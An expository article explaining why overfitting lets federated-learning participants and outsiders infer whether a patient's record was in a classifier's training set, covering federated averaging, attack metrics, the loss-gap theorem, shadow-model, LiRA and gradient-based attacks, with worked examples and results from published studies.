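# Why overfitting makes shared classifiers leak membership information in federated learning

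## Federated learning and the membership question

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with several organisations or devices. Each data holder, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, to a central server. The server averages these parameters and sends the average back for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method and set out its standard procedure, with phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Hospitals have since adopted it because privacy law makes it hard to pool patient files.

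*Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk* describes a classifier trained across groups of patients in Cologne, Bonn and Munich. It uses a tissue slide from someone with cutaneous squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, to predict the risk that the disease will progress. The slides stayed in their own hospitals, and only model parameters were shared. If someone who already has a copy of a patient's slide can work out that it was in the training set, they learn that the patient was treated at one of three hospitals, which the patient may have told nobody. Where membership of the training set is correlated with a diagnosis, it can also reveal the diagnosis. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) point out this danger for health data in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*.

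A record in the training set is a member, and any other record is a non-member. A membership inference attack uses a model to guess which of the two a given record is. In federated learning, an attacker may ask whether any participant trained on the record, or which participant did. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hospitals that jointly train a COVID-19 model, where learning which hospital trained on a patient's record can also hint at where the patient lives.

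A client's update can never contain more information than the raw records and will generally contain much less, as McMahan and colleagues argued. But even a little information can reveal membership, because membership is a single yes-or-no fact. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) warns against assuming that the exchanged updates or the finished model are anonymous, and names membership inference as one of the risks.

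### One round of federated averaging

At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, a long list of parameters $w_t$. It picks some or all of the clients, and each of them downloads $w_t$. Client $k$ has $n_k$ records. It splits them into small batches and, for each batch $b$, shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

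The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions, its gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. One pass through all of a client's records is an epoch. After a fixed number of local epochs the client has its own version of the network, the local model $w_{t+1}^k$, and uploads it. The server then forms the new global model as an average in which each client counts in proportion to its records:

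$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of records across the participating clients. If three clinics hold 500, 300 and 200 records, and a parameter equals 0.40, 0.10 and −0.20 in their local models, its new global value is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.19. The server computes every other parameter the same way, and the next round begins.

Federated training runs over the same records many times. *Efficient Secure Federated Learning via Information-Theoretically Secure Key Distribution* (Donà, Brunner and colleagues, 2026) trained a chest X-ray classifier with six clients for 50 rounds of one local epoch each, so every training image passed through the network about 50 times, in slightly varied crops. *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer* (Tölle, Garthe and colleagues, 2025) averaged weights in the same way across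 eight German university hospitals, but its models locate landmarks and outline calcium deposits in heart scans rather than classify patients.

A client may upload the whole network, the change in the network since the download, or a gradient. These uploads carry similar information. If the client takes a single step on all its data, its local model is $w_t - \eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient, and a server that knows $w_t$ and $\eta$ can solve for $g_k$. If the client takes several steps, the server can recover only their combined effect.

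In many systems, clients send much less than the full network. These systems start from a network already trained on public images, freeze most of it, and let the clients train only the classification head, the last layer, which turns extracted features into class scores. In the sketch-recognition network in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), the frozen part produces 1,280 features and there are ten classes, so the head has 10 × (1,280 + 1) = 12,810 parameters, 1.32% of the total. Donà and colleagues also send only a head, but theirs is larger, with about 229,000 of the network's 803,000 parameters. A shared classifier is any classifier whose parameters a client uploads, whether the full network or only the head. In some federations, clients exchange synthetic records or predictions instead, and *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues,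 2023) covers these methods too.

### Who can inspect which model

The server has access to the most information because, in the basic protocol, it receives every local model in every round. Most of the literature assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) contrasts this with a malicious server, which also tampers with training. Some methods require the server to examine clients individually. In *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026), the server compares the clients' heads to decide which clients should share the rest of their networks. The paper lists as a limitation that those heads can carry information about each client's prediction behaviour.

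Secure aggregation lets the server compute the correct sum of the clients' uploads without reading any single upload. In the version that Donà and colleagues use, the clients form a ring and each neighbouring pair shares a secret key. Every client adds one of its two keys to its upload and subtracts the other, so that each key is added once and subtracted once, and cancels in the server's sum. The server can read a client's upload only if it colludes with both of that client's neighbours. Secure aggregation protects only the local models, because the global model still goes out to everyone.

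In each round it joins, a client receives the global model but not the other clients' local models. It knows what it uploaded, so it can subtract its own contribution from the global model. In a federation of two equally large clinics, each can recover the other's local model exactly by doubling the global model and subtracting its own local model. With three or more clinics, the subtraction leaves a weighted mixture of the others' local models.

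An outsider can normally only send inputs to the final model and read its outputs, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) call black-box access in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore also compute the hidden-layer outputs and the gradient of the loss on any record. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) describes a typical outsider, who knows the training algorithm, its settings and the number of clients, and can query the global model, but does not know which client held the record.

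*Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026) treats black-box access as the more realistic assumption for deployed systems. This is reasonable for outsiders, provided nobody extracts the model from a device that runs it, but it understates the access of the server and the clients, since federated averaging gives them the model's parameters. They can also keep a copy from every round, which allows attacks that track a record over time.

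### The membership experiment

To measure leakage, researchers use a guessing game that Yeom and colleagues formalised. Somebody draws a training set from a population and trains a model on it. A fair coin then decides where the challenge record comes from: on one side, a random pick from the training set; on the other, a fresh draw from the population. The attacker receives the record with its correct label, access to the model, the size of the training set and knowledge of the population, and has to guess how the coin fell. (A fresh draw can by bad luck also be in the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, exclude such draws; in a large population the difference is negligible.)

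Member and non-member records must come from the same population, so that the attacker cannot infer membership from the record alone and any success above chance has to come from the model. If, for example, the members are instead scans from Cologne and the non-members are scans from a public archive, an attack can score well just by telling two scanners apart.

Two rates describe the guesses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Membership advantage is the first minus the second, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the coin is fair, attack accuracy, the share of correct guesses, carries the same information:

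$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2} = \frac{1 + \text{advantage}}{2}$$

An attack that flags 70% of members and 40% of non-members has an advantage of 0.30 and an accuracy of 65%.

Outside the game, members and non-members are rarely equally common. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate records, of which 100 are members. The same attack flags 70 members and 3,960 non-members, so fewer than 2% of the records it flags are members. Another attack might flag only 5% of members but just 0.1% of non-members. Its accuracy in the game is only 52.45%, but on the 10,000 candidates it flags five members and about ten non-members, so about a third of the records it flags are members.

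Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to show that average accuracy can hide a serious privacy leak. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right with probability 50.05% for any given person. Both have the same accuracy, because 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. Attack B is useless, but Attack A, applied to a training set of 10,000 patients, would identify about ten of them as members with certainty.

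Another common summary, the AUC (the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR), has the same weakness. Most attacks give each record a score and flag the records above some threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and guessing gives 50%. Carlini and colleagues put the AUC of Attack A at about 51%, but calculating it gives 50.05%. More than half of a typical AUC comes from thresholds that no sensible attacker would use, because at those thresholds the attack wrongly flags over half of all non-members.

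They recommend fixing a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the true positive rate there. At 0.001%, Attack A identifies about 0.1% of members and Attack B about 0.001%, a hundredfold difference that accuracy does not distinguish. *LeakBoost* (2026) calls this measure the convention in recent work and reports the full AUC only as a supplement. Much of the earlier literature reports only accuracy or AUC, and even when those values are low, a few records may still be exposed.

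### Overfitting and the generalisation gap

A model overfits when it does much better on the records it trained on than on new records from the same population. This difference is called the generalisation gap. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier that correctly classifies 198 of its 200 training records (99%) but only 81 of 100 new patients (81%). Its gap is 18 percentage points. A second classifier that scores 84% on its training records and 81% on new ones has a gap of 3 points. The two are equally accurate on new patients, so test accuracy alone does not reveal overfitting.

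Some gap between a classifier's accuracy on its training data and on new data is normal. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, using several standard measures against overfitting. It reached a respectable 92% accuracy on new pictures but got nearly every training picture right, a gap of 8 points.

Accuracy can miss part of the gap. Imagine a model that classifies every record correctly, giving the right class a probability of 0.99 on training records and 0.70 on new ones. The accuracy gap is zero. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, and here it averages 0.01 on members and 0.36 on non-members. Yeom and colleagues therefore define the gap through the loss:

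$$R_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{population}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{training set}}[\ell]$$

with both averages also taken over the training sets that might have been drawn. The subtraction runs the other way round from the accuracy version because a low loss is good. This is the quantity that they go on to tie to membership advantage by proof.

In a federation, each local model has a gap between its accuracy on its client's training records and its accuracy on other records from the same client's population. The global model has a corresponding gap for the federation as a whole. Measuring either gap requires records that the model has not trained on but that come from the same population as its training data. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment, the clients' training accuracy ended at 91.49%, while accuracy on the common evaluation set was 97.64%. The resulting gap of about minus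 6 points does not measure overfitting, because the clients had deliberately been given the drawings that were hardest for the starting model, and nearly 80% of the evaluation images came from the data on which that model had trained. Perifanis and Pavlidis document this overlap and use the evaluation set only to compare federated runs. Hospitals with different patients pose a milder form of the same problem. If a model trained in Cologne is less accurate in Munich, part of the drop may come from differences between the two cities' patients rather than from overfitting.

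## How overfitting turns predictions into membership evidence

Training lowers a classifier's loss on its training records, and on other records only to the extent that they resemble the training records. Anyone who has the classifier and a correctly labelled record can compute the loss on that record with a single pass through the network, and a low loss is some evidence that the record is a member of the training set. In a federation, the server can run this check on every local model, and each client can run it on the global model. Yeom and colleagues worked out how strong this evidence is.

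### The bounded-loss attack

Their argument has four premises:

1. Members and non-members come from the same population, as in the guessing game.
2. The attacker knows the record's correct label and can obtain the model's prediction for it. Together these give the loss $\ell$.
3. The loss always lies between 0 and some known number $B$.
4. The model has overfitted, so the gap $R_{\text{gen}}$ is positive.

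The attacker answers "non-member" with probability $\ell/B$, which premise 3 keeps between 0 and 1, and "member" otherwise. For a record with zero loss, the answer is always "member", and for a record with a loss of $B/2$, either answer is equally likely. By the theorem, this attacker's membership advantage is exactly $R_{\text{gen}}/B$.

The proof takes three lines. For a record with loss $\ell$, the attacker answers "member" with probability $1 - \ell/B$. Averaging this over the members gives the true positive rate, and averaging it over fresh draws from the population gives the false positive rate:

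$$\text{TPR} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training set}}[\ell]}{B}, \qquad \text{FPR} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{population}}[\ell]}{B}$$

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{population}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{training set}}[\ell]}{B} = \frac{R_{\text{gen}}}{B}$$

The attacker knows the exact loss but still answers at random, so that the chance of each answer changes linearly with the loss. As a result, only the two average losses matter. The proof assumes nothing about the type of network, the training algorithm or how the losses spread around their averages. Premise 4 affects only the sign of the result, and without a gap this attacker does no better than guessing.

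For a classifier, the simplest bounded loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a wrong one. With this loss, $B = 1$ and the attack involves no randomness. It labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise. The average 0-1 loss is the error rate, so the attack's advantage equals training accuracy minus accuracy on new records.

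Suppose a clinic's classifier scores 100% on its training records and 75% on new ones. The rule flags every member and 75% of non-members, so its advantage is 0.25 and its accuracy is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 62.5%. Given 200 members and 200 non-members, it flags all 200 members and 150 non-members, so 57% of the flagged records are members. The 50 unflagged records are all non-members.

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can hardly improve on this. Bentley, Gibney and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics*, considered attackers who know that label, the model's training and test accuracy, and the share $q$ of members among the candidates. They proved that the most accurate of these attackers calls a correctly classified record a member only if

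$$q \times \text{training accuracy} \;\geq\; (1 - q) \times \text{test accuracy}$$

With equal numbers of members and non-members, this is the same rule as before. For the clinic, the condition holds when members make up at least three sevenths (about 43%) of the candidates. If they are rarer, labeling everyone a non-member is most accurate, because a correct classification multiplies the odds of membership by only 1/0.75, or 1.33. An accuracy gap of 25 points therefore provides some evidence of membership, but only weak evidence about any one patient.

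### Confidence after training accuracy reaches 100%

Most classifiers also output a probability for each class, which gives more evidence of membership than the label alone. The usual cross-entropy loss reaches zero only when the correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, which a standard classifier can approach but never reach. The gradient therefore stays nonzero even after the classifier labels every training record correctly, and further epochs keep raising the probabilities of the correct classes.

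Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, tracked a network as it learned to sort small colour pictures into the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Between epochs 110 and 200, training accuracy rose from 99.02% to 99.98% and test accuracy from 61.64% to 62.34%, so the gap between them barely changed. Over the same epochs, the average loss on the training pictures (members) fell tenfold, from 0.054 to 0.005, while the loss on new pictures (non-members) stayed near 1.7. These losses correspond to a probability for the right class that rose from about 95% to 99.5% on members and stayed at about 18% on non-members. An attacker who looks only at whether answers are right or wrong gains almost nothing from those 90 epochs, but the attacks tested in the paper became steadily more accurate as training went on. *Membership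 Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) describes the same widening separation between members and non-members in a different network, trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of the pictures.

The bounded-loss attacker cannot make full use of this separation, so the theorem gives only a lower bound on the leakage, and the best attack can do far better. The imagined model from before is always right, with probabilities of 0.99 on training records and 0.70 on new ones, so the correct-means-member rule has no advantage against it. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, so the theorem applies only after the loss is capped. With a cap of 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01, the bounded-loss attacker gets an advantage of 0.35/4.6, or about 0.08. Yet an attacker who flags every record with a probability above 0.85 makes no mistakes.

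The table below uses Chen and colleagues' benchmark to compare the accuracy of two attacks on real networks. The first is the correct-means-member rule, whose accuracy is calculated from each network's accuracy gap. The second flags a record as a member when the probability of its correct class exceeds a threshold. Either an auditor who knows the true members sets the thresholds, or an attacker has to estimate them on imitation models.

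| Pictures and network | Accuracy gap (points) | Correct-means-member rule | Confidence attack, auditor's thresholds | Confidence attack, attacker's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 37.6 | 68.8% | 81.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-100, four-layer network | 16.2 | 58.1% | 65.1% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained Swin-T | 13.6 | 56.8% | 67.8% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10.9 | 55.5% | 66.2% | 60.7% |
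| ImageNet100, WideResNet-28 | 4.5 | 52.3% | 62.9% | 56.0% |

The auditor's figures are probably somewhat too high, because the auditor tunes the thresholds on the same records that the attack classifies. But even with the attacker's own thresholds, using confidence is more accurate than the simple rule in every row, by 3 to 12 percentage points. The attack is usually more accurate when the gap is larger, though the four-layer network has a larger gap than the Swin-T and leaks less.

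### Thresholds and Gaussian errors

Yeom and colleagues also analysed an attacker who knows how a model's errors are distributed and picks the likelier explanation for the error on a given record. The analysis concerns models that predict a number, such as a drug dose. The error $\varepsilon$ is the true value minus the prediction. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve around zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$ on the training set and a larger standard deviation $\sigma_D$ in the population. Small errors are then more typical of members and large errors of non-members. The attacker's threshold lies where the two curves cross:

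$$\frac{1}{\sigma_S}\, e^{-\varepsilon^2/2\sigma_S^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_D}\, e^{-\varepsilon^2/2\sigma_D^2}$$

Writing $r$ for the ratio $\sigma_D/\sigma_S$ and solving for the error gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{eq}} = \sigma_D \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln r}{r^2 - 1}}$$

The attacker calls a record a member if its error is smaller than this in either direction. A normally distributed error falls within $t$ standard deviations of zero with probability $\text{erf}(t/\sqrt{2})$, where erf is the error function found in any statistics package. Applying this to members and then to non-members, and subtracting, yields the theorem:

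$$\text{advantage} = \text{erf}\!\left(r\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right) - \text{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln r}{r^2-1}}\right)$$

If errors are spread twice as widely in the population as on the training set, the threshold is 1.36 training standard deviations. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors within it, so the advantage is about 0.32. The advantage is about 0.05 when the population spread is only 10% wider and about 0.65 when it is five times as wide, and it approaches 1 as the ratio of the two spreads grows.

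An attacker who knows only the training spread can set the threshold at $\sigma_S$. At a ratio of 2, this labels 68% of members and 38% of non-members as members, an advantage of 0.30, so not knowing the other spread reduces the advantage very little. Yeom and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on linear models and decision trees, with data that included the warfarin doses of 4,819 patients. When the attacker knew both spreads, the results agreed with the theory. The attacker who knew only one did better than the theory predicts, because real training errors cluster more tightly around zero than they would under a bell curve.

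The same idea applies to classifiers, although their cross-entropy loss is never negative and so cannot follow a bell curve around zero. The loss-threshold attack flags a record if its loss is below the average training loss, which developers often publish. It needs one query to the model. On sets with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack found more than 99% of the members. Its precision, the share of flagged records that were members, was 50.5% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 69.4% for CIFAR-10 and 87.4% for CIFAR-100. These figures imply advantages of roughly 0.02, 0.55 and 0.85.

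### Shadow models

Yeom and colleagues compared their one-query attack with a much more laborious one from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which trains a second classifier to recognise members from a model's outputs. The attacker first collects records that resemble the target's training data and uses them to train several shadow models in the same way that the owner trained the target. Because the attacker chose each shadow model's training set, they know which records are its members. They query each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of others, and label the outputs "in" or "out". They then use these labelled outputs to train one attack model for each class. Finally, they query the target about the record of interest and pass the output to the attack model for that record's class.

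The experiments used sensitive data, including the shopping histories of 197,324 people and records of 67,330 hospital stays in Texas. Each shopping history was reduced to 600 yes-or-no entries for products, and the target had to assign the shopper to one of up to 100 purchasing styles. For the hospital stays, the target had to predict the patient's main procedure. For both datasets, the researchers drew 10,000 records at random and had a commercial Google service train the target, without being able to see what kind of model it built. When the shadow models were trained only on synthetic shopping records, which the attacker found by querying the target, the attack's precision was 90%, compared with 94% when they were trained on real records, but it identified only about half of the members.

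Bentley and colleagues later calculated what precision the correct-means-member rule would reach on the same Google models. The gap between training and test accuracy explains most of the attack's success in some rows and little of it in others:

| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision of the simple rule | Precision of the shadow-model attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
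| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 53.6% | 55.0% |
| Hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 56.4% | 65.7% |
| Locations visited, 30 classes | 100% | 67.3% | 59.8% | 67.8% |
| Purchases, 50 classes | 100% | 69.3% | 59.1% | 86.0% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 60.3% | 93.5% |

The last three models have similar gaps, between 31 and 34 points, but the attack's precision ranges from 68% to 94%. Shokri and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the number of classes. A model with more classes has to learn finer distinctions from fewer examples of each class, and it also gives the attacker more probabilities to use.

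Leakage also depends on the kind of model. Shokri and colleagues used commercial services to train three models on the 100-class purchase data. The two Amazon models had gaps of 47 and 50 points between training and test accuracy, and the attack's median precision across classes was higher on the more overfitted one, at 84% compared with 74%. The Google model had the smallest gap, 34 points, but the highest median precision, 94%. Shokri and colleagues concluded that overfitting is an important cause of leakage but not the only one.

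Much of the membership evidence lies in the classifier's probabilities. On a locally trained purchase classifier with 66% test accuracy, the shadow-model attack was 92% accurate when it could read the full list of probabilities, but 66% accurate when the model returned only its predicted class. If training accuracy was close to 100%, a simple rule that calls a record a member when the model classifies it correctly, and a non-member otherwise, would have been about 67% accurate. On the hospital data, the attack's accuracy fell from 83% to 73%, and the same calculation gives about 72.5% for the simple rule. With only the predicted class, the attack therefore did about as well as the rule. A federation cannot hide the probabilities from its participants by returning only the predicted class, because anyone with the parameters can compute them. The parameters also allow attacks that use gradients.

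### Small gaps and individual records

Overfitting is enough for leakage because, if a model has a gap and the premises hold, at least one attack beats guessing. But the theorem doesn't show that a model with a small gap is safe. For example, a model could have a loss of exactly 0.3 on every member, and on non-members a loss of 0.1 half of the time and 0.5 the other half. Both averages are 0.3, so $R_{\text{gen}}$ is zero and the bounded-loss attacker does no better than guessing. But an attacker who flags every record with a loss of 0.3 is always right. This example is idealized, but Yeom and colleagues also proved that someone can rig a training algorithm to reveal its members almost perfectly while its gap stays close to zero.

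A guarantee of safety would have to cover every possible attack, and Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023) warn in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* that the failure of any particular attack does not provide one. They derived the quantity that limits how well the best attack can do. It measures how much the statistical relationship between the trained parameters and a record differs when the record comes from the training set rather than from new data. The loss gap compares the same two cases using a single average, so it can miss differences that another attack would find. Aubinais and colleagues also proved that an attack based on the loss can identify members almost perfectly for regression models that fit their training data very closely.

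In their benchmark, Chen and colleagues took a network already trained on other pictures and trained it further on CIFAR-100, which left an accuracy gap of 18.5 points. The correct-means-member rule would be 59.3% accurate, as calculated from that gap. The confidence attack reached only 58.2%, even with the auditor's thresholds. Another attack, which estimates for each picture how confident the network would be if that picture were a non-member, reached 72.6%. Testing this network with the confidence attack alone would have missed most of the leakage.

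The accuracy gap is still a useful warning sign in practice. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, attacked more than 1,000 image classifiers with the same architecture and training records, and measured the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This rate rose clearly with the gap, but it differed by up to a factor of ten among models with the same gap, and models that were more accurate on new pictures tended to leak more. Carlini and colleagues had found differences of up to a hundredfold between models that generalise equally well. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the models in that earlier work were trained on different sets of records, some easier to attack than others. If so, the gap is a better guide for comparing two ways of training on the same records than for comparing two clinics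 with different patients.

The theorem is also about averages over records, which can hide very unequal risks. Suppose that 25% of the clinic's patients have an unusual form of the disease, which the classifier recognises only in patients it trained on, and that it classifies every typical patient correctly whether or not it trained on them. Suppose also that the attacker can tell from a record which form the patient has. A correct classification then proves membership for a patient with the unusual form, but does not reveal whether a typical patient was in the training set. The rule's average advantage is still 0.25, but the whole risk falls on a quarter of the patients.

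Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, derived the gap for a single record in linear regression. They compared the expected loss on record $i$ when the model trains without it and when it trains with it. For a large training set the difference is approximately

$$\frac{2\, \varepsilon_i^2\, h_i}{n - p}$$

where $n$ is the number of training records and $p$ the number of features. The leverage $h_i$ measures how far the record's features lie from the typical ones, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the distance between its outcome and what the true relationship would predict. A record with twice the leverage and three times the error of another has a gap about 18 times as large. The most exposed patients are those who are both unusual and hard to predict. More training data lowers the risk for each of them, but the differences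 between them remain.

A single loss threshold for all records ignores these differences. Carlini and colleagues tested one on their classifier with the 8-point gap. It was 60% accurate, compared with 54% for the rule that labels every correctly classified record a member, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Only 48% of the 1% of records with the lowest loss were members, even though the attack ranks these records as the most likely to be members. An easy picture gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The 1% of records with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack could rule out membership for some records but could not reliably identify members.

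The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, trains shadow models with and without the record in question, then checks which group's losses on that record are more like the target model's. At low false positive rates, it succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that repeated runs often flagged different records at the strictest thresholds, although the overall ranking of records from most to least exposed remained informative. LiRA is therefore more reliable for identifying which kinds of patients are at risk than for proving, from one run, that a particular patient was in the training set.

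## What the parameters of an uploaded classifier reveal

Anyone who holds a classifier's parameters can compute both its probabilities and the gradient of the loss on any record. The gradient measures how the parameters would have to change to fit that record better. It is usually small if the network has trained on the record for many epochs, so a small gradient is evidence of membership.

### The gradient at the last layer

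For the classification head, the gradient has a simple formula. The head multiplies the features $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$, with one row per class, and adds a constant for each class. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let $y$ be the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The cross-entropy loss is

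$$\ell = -\sum_c y_c \ln p_c = -\sum_c y_c z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to the score $z_c$ is $p_c - y_c$, the error in the probability of class $c$. The weight $W_{ck}$ affects the loss only through $z_c$, which rises by $h_k$ for each unit of increase in the weight. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ck}} = (p_c - y_c)\,h_k, \qquad \text{or for the whole matrix} \qquad \nabla_W \ell = (p - y)\,h^{\top}$$

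The norm of this matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is $\lVert p - y \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert$, the length of the error times the length of the feature vector.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on a training record and 0.70 on a new one. On the training record, the error is (−0.01, 0.01) and the gradient norm is about 0.014 times the norm of the feature vector $h$. On the new record, the error is (−0.30, 0.30) and the gradient norm is about 0.42 times the norm of $h$. If the two feature vectors have the same norm, the new record's gradient is 30 times as large as the training record's.

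Training produces this difference because each step on a record subtracts $\eta(p-y)h^{\top}$ from $W$. This changes the record's own scores by $-\eta \lVert h \rVert^2 (p-y)$, which raises the score of the correct class and lowers the others. For a different record with features $h'$, the same step changes the scores by $-\eta (h \cdot h')(p-y)$, and $h \cdot h'$ is large only if the two records have similar features. Each epoch therefore reduces the error on members directly, but reduces the error on a non-member only to the extent that it resembles them.

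A trained classifier can still have large gradients on its members. Training converges where the gradients of all the training records add up to roughly zero, and in a simple classifier large gradients from different records can cancel out. Only a classifier flexible enough to fit its training records individually can bring each member's gradient close to zero.

The formula also shows that the head's gradient adds little information beyond the probabilities. Anyone who sees all the probabilities and knows the label can already compute $p - y$, so the gradient adds only $h$. If clients train a head on top of a frozen public network, everyone can compute $h$, and it is the same whether or not the record was a member. Any further evidence of membership has to come from layers that training has changed, or from the weights themselves.

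### Gradient attacks on finished models

Nasr and colleagues built one of the first membership inference attacks to use gradients. They turned to gradients after finding that feeding the outputs of the hidden layers to an existing black-box attack barely improved it. They also attacked federations over several rounds, but their stand-alone experiments, each on a single finished model, isolate what access to the parameters adds.

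Their attack is a neural network. For each candidate record, the attacker runs the target model forwards to collect the loss and every layer's output, then backwards to collect the gradient at every layer. Separate small networks process these inputs, and another combines the results into an estimated probability that the record is a member. For CIFAR-100, the researchers trained the attack on 25,000 of the target's 50,000 training pictures, labelled as members, and 5,000 other pictures, labelled as non-members. They tested it on another 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members.

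The attack did not depend heavily on knowing half of the training set, which few real attackers do. With 10,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, its accuracy on AlexNet, an older image network, dropped from 75.1% to 73.2%. Another version needed no known members. It compressed the information about each record into one number, sorted the records into two clusters and labelled the records in the cluster with the smaller gradients as members. This version reached 75.0% on AlexNet and 71.2% on DenseNet, a more modern network.

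The researchers also tracked the last-layer gradient norm as a network trained on the 100-class purchase data. The norm fell over the epochs for members but not for non-members.

The table below compares their attacks with the correct-means-member rule, whose accuracy follows from each model's training and test accuracy.

| Data and network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correct-means-member rule | Black-box attack | Gradient attack |
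|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 99% | 44% | 77.5% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 89% | 73% | 58.0% | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% | 82% | 59.0% | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| Hospital stays, fully connected | 81.6% | 52% | 64.8% | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Purchases, fully connected | 100% | 80% | 60.0% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

AlexNet has by far the largest gap, and on it the simple rule beats both trained attacks. The head's gradient contains $p - y$, which shows whether the prediction was right, so the gradient attack had enough information to match the rule but did not use all of it. The measured accuracies are therefore lower bounds on the leakage.

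On DenseNet and the purchase model, the simple rule would be right only about 60% of the time, while the gradient attack reached 74.3% and 73.4%. The gradients added about 6 percentage points to the black-box attack on both models, compared with 1 point on AlexNet. Nasr and colleagues give two black-box figures for DenseNet, 54.5% in their introduction and 67.7% in their results table. The higher figure is more plausible, because 54.5% would be worse than the simple rule. With the higher figure, the gradients add 6.6 points instead of nearly 20.

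ResNet and DenseNet have similar gaps between training and test accuracy, 16 and 18 points, but the gradient attack was 10 points more accurate on DenseNet. The gradient norms of members and non-members also overlapped less on DenseNet. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity, since this DenseNet has 25.6 million parameters and the ResNet 1.7 million. DenseNet's closer fit to its training data may also explain the difference. It classified all of its training pictures correctly, while ResNet misclassified 11% of them, and the gradient formula gives a misclassified picture a large gradient even if it is a member. This comparison of two networks cannot separate the effect of size from that of a closer fit.

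### Evidence beyond the loss

Theorists disagree about whether an ideal attacker needs the parameters. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived the best possible attack under a few assumptions about how trained parameters are distributed. It uses only the loss, so under those assumptions black-box access is as good as white-box access. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that the best attack does need the parameters when models are trained with stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch method that clients normally use. Their attack uses both the slope and the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters.

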